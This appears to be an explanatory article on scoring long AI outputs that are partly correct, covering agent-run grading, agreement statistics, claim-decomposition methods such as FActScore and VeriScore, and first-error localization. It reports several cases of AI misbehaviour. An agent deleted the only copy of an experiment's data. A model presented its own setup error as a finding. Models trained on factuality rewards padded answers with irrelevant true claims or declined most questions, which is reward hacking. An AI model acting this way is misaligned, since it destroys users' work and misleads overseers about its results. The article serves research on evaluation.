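# How to grade long AI outputs that are partly correct

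## What a score for a partly correct output has to do

AI systems produce research reports, mathematical proofs and agent runs. An agent run is the full record of an agent's attempt at a task: its thoughts, its actions and their results. Most of these outputs are long, and most mix sound work with mistakes, and someone has to turn that mixture into a score or a verdict. Examiners have always done this with essays and proofs, but an AI system can produce work faster than anyone can read it, and its developers often use the score directly in training.

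Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran into this problem when it tested six models on its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for an employee in the November round. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

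Work can earn most of the marks and still fail. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about as much context as a new hire would get, and one attempt per task with no human help. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the marking scheme, a task-specific list of what earns and loses points. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts that as a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

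They also warn against taking a score of 65% to mean that the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, since the models may be earning their points on the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. A marking scheme with separate items for running the experiment, tabulating the results and writing them up could give this work most of the points, even though the finding was an artefact of the setup.

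### Why long outputs are rarely all right or all wrong

The longer an output is, the more likely it is to contain an error, even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose a text makes n claims, each a statement that a reader can check by itself, and each claim has the same independent chance p of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 2%, a summary of 10 claims contains an error 18% of the time and a report of 100 claims 87% of the time, though both are 98% correct on average. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) uses this formula to distinguish how often a memo's claims are false from whether someone who reads the whole memo will encounter a false claim without knowing which one it is.

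In *DealsFlow* (2026), a study of an AI system that screens start-ups for investors, two reviewers checked the 240 cited claims in 20 reports and found 84.2% fully supported, but 14 of the reports still needed at least one correction. The reviewers also found nine material issues that the reports had left out. A percentage of supported claims can't reflect such omissions, because it covers only the claims a report makes.

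Agent runs violate the assumption of independence because each step (one unit of a run, which a grader judges valid or invalid) builds on earlier ones. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, measured how strongly errors cluster. After a valid step, the next step was invalid 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in general computer use. After an invalid step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. Some of this increase comes from inherited errors, which are steps that are invalid only because they rely on an earlier invalid step.

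The software-engineering runs averaged 28 steps and the computer-use runs 33. At those rates, if the chance of a first mistake stayed constant from step to step, roughly 43% of the software-engineering runs and 17% of the computer-use runs would finish without any mistakes. The rest would start with correct steps, make a mistake, and continue with a mix of correct and incorrect steps. The agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The last step is a poor guide to whether a run succeeded, since it looked correct by itself in 84.1% of the failed runs.

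Careful reading would catch many of these faults, but there is too much to read. This is half of the problem researchers call scalable oversight, which is supervising AI work that is too long, too plentiful or too hard for people to check in full. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two standard definitions with different emphases. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on making good use of limited human oversight in training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. An overseer (the person or institution responsible for judging the system's work, whatever help they use) can use sampling or AI assistance when time is short, but more time would not give them the ability to judge work that is too hard for them. *Comprehension Audits* found progress on scalable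 oversight in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### A ten-step run and its four scores

Suppose a company asks an agent for a sales report covering several countries. The agent takes ten steps.

| Step | What the agent does | Valid on its face | Valid when inherited errors count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loads the sales data | yes | yes |
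| 2 | Cleans the data | yes | yes |
| 3 | Converts currencies at the wrong year's rates | no | no |
| 4 | Computes totals from the converted figures | yes | no |
| 5 | Computes growth rates from them | yes | no |
| 6 | Draws charts from them | yes | no |
| 7 | Checks staffing from a separate file, correctly | yes | yes |
| 8 | Needlessly deletes the only copy of the raw data | no | no |
| 9 | Draws a recommendation from the growth rates | yes | no |
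| 10 | Formats the report and leaves a typo | no | no |

A step is valid on its face if the agent correctly handled the inputs it had. Seven steps pass that test, for a score of 0.7. However, the totals in step 4 are correctly calculated from wrong numbers, and everything based on those totals inherits the error. If inherited errors count, only steps 1, 2 and 7 are correct, and the score falls to 0.3. A grader (the human or AI model that assigns the score) who gives credit only up to the first error stops after step 2 and awards 0.2, which gives no credit for the correct staffing check in step 7. The grader may also apply a gate, a rule by which one serious failure caps the whole score or sets it to zero. With a gate on irreversible harm, step 8 reduces the score to 0.

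Nobody has disputed a single fact about the run, and the score has moved from 0.7 to nothing.

Step 8 is less contrived than it may look, because Rahman and colleagues found a case much like it. An agent building a software project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Weeks of computation were lost, but the automatic check marked the task as solved.

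Graders have to choose what counts as an error. Rahman and colleagues count a step as wrong only if it is a decision that changes something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and takes the agent off every path that could still solve the task. The typo in step 10 fails the last condition. The deletion in step 8 arguably fails it too, because the agent can still finish the report from the cleaned data. If so, the score at face value rises to 0.9, and the most damaging act of the run does not lower it. Rahman and colleagues check for such acts in a separate safety audit of every run, including those that passed.

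### Four uses of a score

Which of the four numbers is right depends on what the overseer wants to do with it.

Often the overseer only has to accept or reject the work. The sales report has to be rejected because its recommendation rests on wrong growth rates, but a pass mark of 0.6 on the face-value score would let it through. Rules for acceptance therefore tend to make certain items compulsory. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes a study in which Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, took this approach. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each of 322 real jobs and sorted them into critical, important, optional and pitfall. A job counted as complete only if the work met every critical and important criterion. Such a rule treats a near miss and a disaster alike, which does no harm if the work is going back anyway.

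Ranking attempts is different because only the order of the scores matters. Suppose a second agent converts the currencies correctly and deletes nothing, but makes four small mistakes that don't affect other steps: a mislabelled axis in step 6, a misspelled department in step 7, a wrong page reference in step 9 and a typo in step 10. At face value, this run scores 0.6 and ranks below the first run, which scores 0.7. It ranks higher under each of the other three rules, and any manager would prefer it. Choosing well among attempts can improve results considerably. When Rahman and colleagues had a small trained model pick the best of several runs per task, the success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer-use tasks, rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

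A grader can score outputs far too high or too low and still rank them well. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, describe an AI grader that gave 9.26 to a long answer about computational chemistry, where the human score was 5.87. Most of the answer covered the general topic, and only a few sentences addressed the actual question. On a software question, the same grader gave 8.85 where the human score was 5.37. If it inflated every score by the same three and a half points, it would still rank outputs correctly, but its scores would be no use for deciding which ones to accept. The inflation is uneven, however. Chen and colleagues tested AI graders on outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly by whether they put pairs of outputs in the right order. The best combination of model and instructions reached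 an average accuracy of 0.67, against 0.5 for guessing.

A single number is close to useless for diagnosing faults. The person repairing the sales report needs to know that step 3 used the wrong rates, because correcting it and rerunning the later calculations also repairs steps 4, 5, 6 and 9. Step 8 needs a different fix, probably removing the agent's permission to delete files. Diagnosis requires either claim decomposition (splitting a text into claims and checking each one) or error localization (finding where the output goes wrong). Either procedure can also produce a score, but the person making the repairs uses the list of faults.

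The last use is training, where the score becomes a reward. The model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the model drifts towards whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

A score used as a training reward has to differ between attempts at the same task. Group relative policy optimization, a common training method that Rahman and colleagues also use, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a strict gate gives every attempt a zero, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that task. Training therefore favours partial credit, meaning a score between zero and full marks for work that is incomplete or partly wrong.

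But partial credit also has to remain a good measure when a model is trained to maximize it. Under the face-value rule, an agent could add ten trivial but valid steps to the sales run, for example by reopening the same file ten times. Its score would rise from 7 out of 10 to 17 out of 20, or 0.85, even though the currencies would still be wrong and the data still gone. Raising the measured score without doing the intended task better is called reward hacking. A person using the same rule to rank a few reports might never run into this problem, because no model was trained against the rule to produce them.

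### Measuring whether graders agree

Any of these scores is only as reliable as its grader. The usual way to test a grader is to compare its labels with those of another grader or of experts. Exact agreement, the share of items on which the two give the same label, is simple to interpret but can easily mislead.

Suppose 95% of the steps in a set of runs are valid, and a grader passes every step without looking. The grader agrees with the experts 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

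κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

C is the sum, across labels, of one grader's rate of using the label times the other's. Here the lazy grader says "valid" 100% of the time and the experts say it 95% of the time, so that label contributes 0.95. The lazy grader never says "invalid" and the experts say it 5% of the time, so that label contributes 0. C is therefore 0.95, the same as A, and kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means agreement worse than chance.

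Of 1,000 steps, 50 are invalid. A grader who reads the steps flags 50, of which 30 are invalid, and so misses 20 invalid steps and wrongly flags 20 valid ones. Exact agreement is 96%, one percentage point higher than for the grader who never read the steps, while kappa is 0.58.

Published figures show the same effect. The two reviewers in *DealsFlow* agreed on 92.9% of claims, with a kappa of 0.751. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of wrongly sourced numbers in papers by AI research agents, two annotators agreed on 93.8% of 48 claims, with a kappa of 0.89. The raw figures are nearly identical, but the kappas differ because most claims in *DealsFlow* fell under one label, which made chance agreement more likely. Calculated from the published figures, chance agreement was about 72% in *DealsFlow* and about 43% in *Beyond fabrication*. Human labels can also be less consistent than one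 high agreement figure suggests. When an annotator in *Beyond fabrication* relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels, the two sets matched 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.56.

Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. That works for valid/invalid verdicts but not for marks out of seven, where 0 against 7 is a much worse error than 6 against 7. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of three marks counts nine times as much as a gap of one. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap to the average squared gap expected by chance. The result can be high even when the grader gets no mark exactly right. For example, if eight proofs deserve 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7, a grader who swaps neighbouring marks would give 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7 and 6. The average squared gap is 1, compared with 10.5 expected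 by chance, so quadratic weighted kappa is 0.90.

Like Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, but it works for any number of graders and even when some graders skip items. The user chooses how to measure disagreement, so it can be used with labels, ranks or marks. It estimates chance disagreement from all the graders' scores pooled together, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each grader's own distribution of scores.

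When the job is to find errors, precision and recall are more informative than agreement. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are invalid, and recall is the share of invalid steps that the grader flagged. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. In the sales run, a grader who flags steps 3 and 7 is right about one of them, so precision is 0.5. Steps 3, 8 and 10 are invalid in their own right, so recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.4. If inherited errors count as well, seven steps are invalid, and the same two flags give a recall of 1/7 and an F1 of 0.22. F1 scores from two studies can't be compared without knowing how each study treats the steps after an error.

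Averaging these measures can also reward a grader that catches no mistakes. Recall has a counterpart for valid steps, which is the share of them that the grader correctly leaves alone. Rahman and colleagues considered averaging the two when they designed the reward for a model that labels steps. They saw that a model that passes every step would get 1 on the valid steps and 0 on the invalid ones, for an average of 0.5. They multiplied the two instead, which gives that model zero on any failed run.

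## Splitting a text into claims and checking each one

All of these measures count units. An agent run is already divided into steps, but a grader has to divide a written report before scoring it. Claim decomposition divides the report into claims, and the score is usually the share of claims that the evidence supports.

Suppose the sales report from the ten-step run contains this sentence: "Brazil was our fastest-growing market last year, with sales up 12%, because we hired more staff there." A grader would handle it as follows.

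1. Select the checkable statements. Evidence could confirm or refute that Brazil grew fastest, that sales there rose 12%, that the company hired more staff there, and that the hiring caused the growth. The last of these is easy to miss, since its only trace in the sentence is the word "because". Advice, opinions and remarks about the report itself drop out at this stage.
2. Make each statement understandable by itself. "Sales were up 12%" becomes "The company's sales in Brazil rose 12% in 2025".
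3. Gather evidence for each statement. It can come from a fixed reference such as the company's accounts, from a web search, or from the passages that the report cites.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the statement. The verdict is usually yes or no, and "no" covers both statements that the evidence contradicts and statements for which the search found nothing.
5. Aggregate the verdicts into a score.

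A grader who relies on the report's own quotations also has to check that they are genuine. In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) built a checker for AI answers to veterinary questions and had six language models quote the passages behind their statements. Mistral Small 4 fabricated more than 14% of its quotations, and the other five models each fabricated 2% or less.

The simplest aggregate is precision. If the grader extracts T claims and finds support for S of them, then

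P = S / T.

Precision rewards an answer for containing very little, because one safe fact scores 1. Researchers therefore pair it with a form of recall. Nobody knows how many true facts a complete answer ought to contain, so they fix a budget of K facts and give full recall to any answer that reaches it:

R at K = min(1, S/K).

F1@K combines the two in the same way as the F1 for error-finding. With K set at 20, four answers to the same question might score like this:

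| Answer | T | S | P | R at 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe sentence | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Short | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Long | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Long and careless | 80 | 40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

This form of the method began with FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. They had language models write biographies, used another model to break each biography into "atomic facts" that each carry one piece of information, and checked those facts against Wikipedia. The score is precision, the share of the facts that Wikipedia supports. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes how two successors changed it.

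SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) covers topics beyond biographies and checks claims with web search instead of Wikipedia. It also added a step that replaces vague references such as "he" or "the company" with specific names, and another that drops claims irrelevant to the question.

VeriScore (Song and colleagues, 2024) extracts only claims that evidence could verify. It uses the surrounding sentences as context during extraction, so it needs no separate revision stage. Song and colleagues objected to SAFE's relevance check because it threw out many verifiable claims, so VeriScore gives credit to any supported claim, relevant or not. This choice matters a great deal when someone trains a model on the score.

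VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims extracted from a pool of answers, so an answer's score depends on which other answers are in the pool. Amatya and colleagues rescored the same biographies using several pools. As K rose from 5 to 29, the F1@K of an untrained model's biographies fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) stopped using K for a similar reason in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* and reported S directly as a measure of detail.

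The choice of evidence changes the score even more. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked the same biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the untrained model's precision dropped from 0.35 to 0.14. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. A true claim that the source doesn't cover is scored the same as a false one, so a low score can come from errors in the text or gaps in the source.

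Two people also labeled 300 claims by hand. Where they gave the same label, VeriScore matched it 84% of the time (kappa 0.65), which is better than the two people's agreement with each other (78%, kappa 0.50). VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so the precision scores it gives are probably too low.

### How good the splits are

The splitting step is noisy. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims less than half the time. Both of their annotators marked 24 of the 300 sampled claims as not claims. (They balanced the sample across verdicts, so 8% isn't an estimate of the overall rate.) In one biography of a singer, VeriScore extracted bare song titles and counted them as supported facts. In another, it counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two separate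 successes.

Different tools seem to make different mistakes when splitting medical text into claims. Kartáč and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that FActScore produced many redundant, incomplete or invented claims, while VeriScore and a later tool called Core often left claims out. Invented claims misrepresent the text being graded, and readers can't detect this from the final score. Omissions are arguably worse in a clinic because the missing claim may be the dose of a drug.

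Claims also have no natural size, and the size chosen has a large effect on the score. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) graded the same answers by claim and by sentence. In biographies by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences were. Sentences in their data held about five claims each, and a single false claim makes a sentence incorrect. If errors were independent, only about 20% of sentences would have been correct, so errors in biographies appear to cluster, as they do in agent runs.

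Very small claims can also be hard to check. One method that Bouchard and colleagues tested turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question several times, and treats inconsistent answers as a sign of error. Their example is the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The obvious question is what her profession was, but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model can give different answers that are all correct. The original sentence listed all five professions and could have been turned into a good question.

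Kartáč and colleagues give the splitting model all the preceding text back to the last heading, so that it can resolve references such as "this drug" or "the second group". They cite Gunjal and Durrett (2024), who argued that the smallest possible claims are often too fragmented to verify. VetScore also weights each claim by the harm it could do if wrong.

### Whether splitting improves the verdict

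Splitting a text into claims takes more time and model calls than giving the whole text to a grader, so it ought to give better results, but the evidence that it does is mixed.

Bouchard and colleagues offer some support for scoring claims rather than whole sentences, though their method uses no outside evidence. They asked a model the same question ten more times and measured how consistently each claim or sentence recurred, on the theory that what a model makes up varies from one answer to the next. They then computed how often a correct claim or sentence got a higher confidence score than an incorrect one; guessing would score 0.5. Across five models and two sets of questions, the best methods reached 0.67 to 0.80 for claims and 0.57 to 0.72 for sentences. These results are not fully comparable, because the claim test excluded subjective claims while the sentence test kept every sentence.

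A confidence score for each claim also makes it possible to edit the text. Removing the least certain claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%, but it meant cutting half of the claims.

Bouchard and colleagues also tested ways of combining the claim scores into one. Averaging predicted the factuality of the whole answer best, and taking the lowest score gave correlations 0.10 to 0.17 lower on average. But they had defined an answer's factuality as the average grade of its claims, which favors averaging. An overseer who has to reject any report with a dangerous error may still want to use the lowest score, and they say the same about high-risk uses.

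Studies disagree on whether splitting helps. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) summarises three from 2024. Tang and colleagues found splitting unnecessary, Wanner and colleagues found that its benefit depended on the method, and Hu and colleagues found that it depended on several things, including how the evidence is attached to each part.

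Akhter and colleagues suspected that evidence explained the conflict. They took 399 complicated rumours posted on Twitter during five news events and split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified and marked the sentences of news coverage that justified the label. A language model (Qwen3-14B) then judged whether each full rumour was true or false, given different help each time. The scores are F1, averaged over the two labels.

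| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated after each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without labels, all the evidence repeated after each | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Only the third arrangement clearly beat leaving the rumour whole. Splitting with the same matched evidence but without the labels did slightly worse than not splitting. Two other collections of claims had neither labels nor matched evidence. Splitting made no significant difference in one (0.737 before, 0.725 after) and made results worse in the other (0.755 before, 0.688 after).

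In the best-scoring setup, the model was given the correct labels, and so the answer to every part of the question. No working grader would have that information, and the gain was still only six points. When Akhter and colleagues used labels that Qwen3-14B had predicted itself, the score fell slightly to 0.60 with matched evidence and sharply to 0.43 with repeated evidence.

The kind of labelling mistake mattered too. Qwen3-14B labelled 24% of the sub-claims false and was right about roughly a quarter of those. Incorrect "false" labels mislead whoever combines the verdicts. A smaller, specially trained model was more cautious and labelled 35% of the sub-claims unverified. This caution does less damage, but the model caught only 4% of the false sub-claims.

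VeriScore runs a separate search for each claim, so it meets at least the first of these conditions. A grader who splits a report into 60 claims and checks each one against the same long bundle of documents is using the setup in which splitting did worst.

### True claims that add up to a false whole

Checking claims one at a time assumes that a text is true if each of its claims is true. Chiang and Lee (2024) found in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* that this assumption fails in an ordinary case, when two people share a name.

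When asked for a biography of Dick Hanley, a Llama 2 model wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a man of the same name from American football. Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography, so its FActScore is 100%, even though the person it describes never existed. Citations don't reveal the error, because each one can lead to a page that supports the claim next to it.

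Chiang and Lee proposed a corrected score, D-FActScore. The grader first groups the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person. The grader then finds the real person who best fits each group and checks the whole group against that person's page alone. In the Hanley biography, all the claims fall into one group, so either the swimmer's facts or the footballer's must fail the check.

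To measure the problem, they collected 500 ambiguous names, each shared by 4.6 people on average, and had the models write biographies from Wikipedia passages. Three annotators then graded 300 of the biographies both ways.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 |

Llama 2 ranks above Tulu 2 on the first score and below it on the second. Chiang and Lee attribute this to Llama 2's skill at copying sentences from the passages, which keeps each claim accurate. But its biographies combined facts about 1.7 people on average while reading as if they described one.

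A language model can do the grouping and checking automatically, and its scores for single biographies correlated at 0.75 with the human scores. But it was too lenient. For Llama 2, it found a gap of only 9 points between the two scores, while the annotators found 16. The models are old and the test is narrow, but the flaw is in the scoring rule and would affect text from any model.

D-FActScore fixes only confusions of identity. Chiang and Lee give an example of another error that it can't catch, a sentence stating that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but one doesn't explain the other. The same problem can occur with the sales report. A splitter that extracts Brazil's growth and Brazil's hiring but drops the link between them will pass the sentence even if that link, which is its main point, is wrong. The grader can check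 the link as a separate claim, but this requires evidence about causes, which is much harder to find than evidence about a headcount. More generally, checking each claim separately ignores how the claims in a report depend on one another.

### Trivial and repeated claims

True but worthless claims can also raise a text's precision. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden consisting of "Biden is a human" repeated ten times would get a perfect FActScore.

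Jiang and colleagues trained two models, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 (a much weaker model from 2019), to write deliberately bad biographies in two styles. One style was uninformative, full of claims that are true of nearly anyone, and the other repeated the model's safest facts in new words. Mistral's normal biographies had a FActScore of 54%, while its uninformative ones scored 83% and its repetitive ones 78%. GPT-2's uninformative biographies scored 82%, well above Mistral's normal ones, but its repetitive ones scored only 35%. The researchers suspect that a model needs to have learned at least something about a person before it can repeat it.

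The proposed remedy, Core, is a step between splitting and checking that selects which claims count. It gives each claim a weight and chooses the set with the largest total weight, under two constraints. First, no chosen claim may entail another, which removes repetitions and claims like "was a pilot" when "was the command module pilot for Apollo 11" is already in the set. Second, a minimum share of the chosen claims must follow from the passage they came from, because splitting sometimes adds unsupported claims.

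The weight measures how surprising a claim is. Jiang and colleagues write down a few statements that are true of any subject in the field, such as "this person exists" and "this person breathes". For a claim c, the weight is

w = −log P(c | the obvious statements),

where a trained model estimates the probability. A claim that is almost certain once one knows the subject is a person has a weight near zero. Their implementation goes further and excludes claims that the obvious statements entail.

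The weights also stop a model from gaining marks by hedging. If a text says both that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails, one claim must be true, so plain precision gives the text half marks. Core instead selects the false combined claim that the coin landed both ways, because that claim is less probable and therefore has a higher weight.

Adding Core to FActScore lowered the scores of Mistral's normal biographies from 54% to 50%, its uninformative ones from 83% to 36%, and its repetitive ones from 78% to 22%. The score for GPT-2's platitudes fell from 82% to under 1%. In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported facts in good biographies and then padded the biographies. With enough padding, the corrupted versions scored higher than the originals under plain FActScore, but never under Core.

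Core can also lower the scores of good text. On medical questions, it reduced the score of normal answers from 83% to 71%. Kartáč and colleagues decided against this kind of hard filtering because it can remove a claim that a vet needed someone to check. A claim can also be surprising, unrepeated and true but still irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues add a factor that sets the weight of irrelevant claims to zero, but it relies on a language model to judge relevance.

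### Using the score as a reward

Jiang and colleagues had to train their models to pad, but a model that receives the score as a reward may learn to pad on its own.

Chen and colleagues encountered this problem while training Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to give more accurate long answers. In an early experiment, they asked the model who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore would rate that answer as both precise and detailed.

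Their reward tries to balance three things:

r = S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μ J.

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 if it doesn't. This term is meant to protect relevance and general quality. The second and third terms have weights λ and μ. Answers in the wrong format get −1.

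The added 1 gives longer answers a small bonus. With 8 supported claims out of 10, the first term is 8/11, or 0.73. With 40 out of 50, it is 40/51, or 0.78, even though the precision is the same. F1@K stops rewarding extra facts once an answer has K supported ones, but this reward keeps giving them a little credit.

Padding raises the score far more when few of the model's claims are supported. Suppose a model makes 8 claims about an obscure person and 2 are supported. The first term is 2/9, or 0.22. If the model adds 20 true statements about the person's profession, the term becomes 22/29, or 0.76. Chen and colleagues set μ to 0.1, so the judge can subtract at most 0.1 for the digression.

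They trained the model with several versions of the reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision term only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
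| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and judge | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All terms (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All terms (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The version with the highest precision also has the worst win rate. Adding a reward for detail to the precision term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but it made the answers less useful. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained more general statements that were less relevant to the question. Someone choosing by precision and the number of supported claims alone would have picked this version.

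The judge's term fixed most of the problem when detail had little weight, but the problem returned at λ = 0.1. This is probably because going from 8 supported claims out of 10 to 40 out of 50 then earns about 0.21 in total, twice the most that the judge's term can add. At λ = 0, the same change earns 0.06.

Chen and colleagues chose the fourth version as their main model, with precision 23 points above the original's. Their final tests used VeriScore again, in its original implementation and with different underlying models, and nobody checked the answers by hand. Any padding that VeriScore mistakes for improvement would therefore count toward the 23 points. The win rate is the only check on this, and it also comes from a language model.

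### Five training methods put to the same test

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method, which they call FactGRPO, along with four others that aim to make models more factual. FLAME and FactAlign learn from stored answers that are already ranked or labelled. KnowRL, FAITH and FactGRPO reward new answers that the model writes during training. The original papers used different models, data and measures, so nobody could compare their results.

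The researchers first rebuilt each of the five methods in its original setting, but could not fully reproduce the results of any. For instance, they reproduced FLAME's improvement in factuality but not the finding that it preserved helpfulness. They then trained the same Llama 3.1 8B model with each method and compared the results with the model before this training, using two sets of short questions and two sets of long answers, one of biographies and one of general factual requests. For the long answers, they computed precision before and after a language model removed claims irrelevant to the question.

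| Model | Biographies | Relevant claims only | General requests | Relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.618 | 0.491 |
| FLAME | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.621 | 0.500 |
| FactAlign | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.598 | 0.484 |
| KnowRL | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.582 | 0.471 |
| FactGRPO | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.624 | 0.471 |
| FAITH | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.101 | 0.097 |

For every model that writes at length, removing irrelevant claims lowers precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general requests. Most of the training methods differ from one another by less than that. The true drop is probably smaller than measured, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the filtering model's removals that they checked, compared with 99% of the claims it kept.

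No method beat the untrained model by a statistically significant margin on the short questions. On the long answers, only two results did, both after the relevance filter. One was FAITH's precision on biographies. FAITH had trained on short answers, and its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. Those biographies contained 0.4 supported claims on average, so FAITH's F1@K was the lowest of all. Amatya and colleagues gave zero precision to any response with no claims. Leaving those responses out raises FAITH's score on general requests from 0.10 to 0.78.

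The other exception is FactGRPO's F1@K on biographies, which rose from 0.325 to 0.342. The gain was significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23.

FactGRPO is open to reward hacking because its reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims in an answer. In one case from the first training run, which left out the judge's term, the model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The precision term gave this answer 0.93.

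It's less clear that training made the padding worse. Irrelevant true claims appeared in 36% to 46% of biographies from the methods that answer at length, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. When the filter removed such claims, the untrained model also lost more precision than FactGRPO on biographies, but less on general requests. Padding clearly raises the reward, but perhaps the model had not trained long enough to take full advantage of this.

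The same limit applies to the disappointing results. Amatya and colleagues trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about 11% of the published run, and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They say their results show what a tenth of the training budget achieves, not whether the method works. The 23-point gain that Chen and colleagues reported still has no independent confirmation, but this attempt doesn't refute it.

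KnowRL's result needs no such allowance, because it comes from the model its developers released. KnowRL trains on short questions and gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher when p is below two thirds. On 500 hard factual questions, the released model's reported accuracy, which leaves out declined questions, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published improvement. But the share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

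## Finding the first step that goes wrong

In a proof or an agent run, most steps depend on earlier ones, so a grader who judges each step separately keeps finding effects of the same mistake. In the sales run, step 3 converts the currencies at the wrong rates, and steps 4, 5, 6 and 9 are wrong only because of it. Graders can reasonably disagree about whether those four steps count as errors, but not about step 3. The first error is therefore the easiest to define, and error localization usually means finding it.

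The first error is also the most useful one to know about when repairing the work. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) told eight open models that an answer of theirs was wrong and had them find the first mistake and restart from the point before it. The new attempt succeeded two to four times as often when the restart actually came before the first error.

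The procedure is short:

1. Number the steps.
2. Starting from the first, judge each step using only the task and what had happened by then.
3. Stop at the first step that can't be justified and record its number. If there is none, record that the run contains no error.

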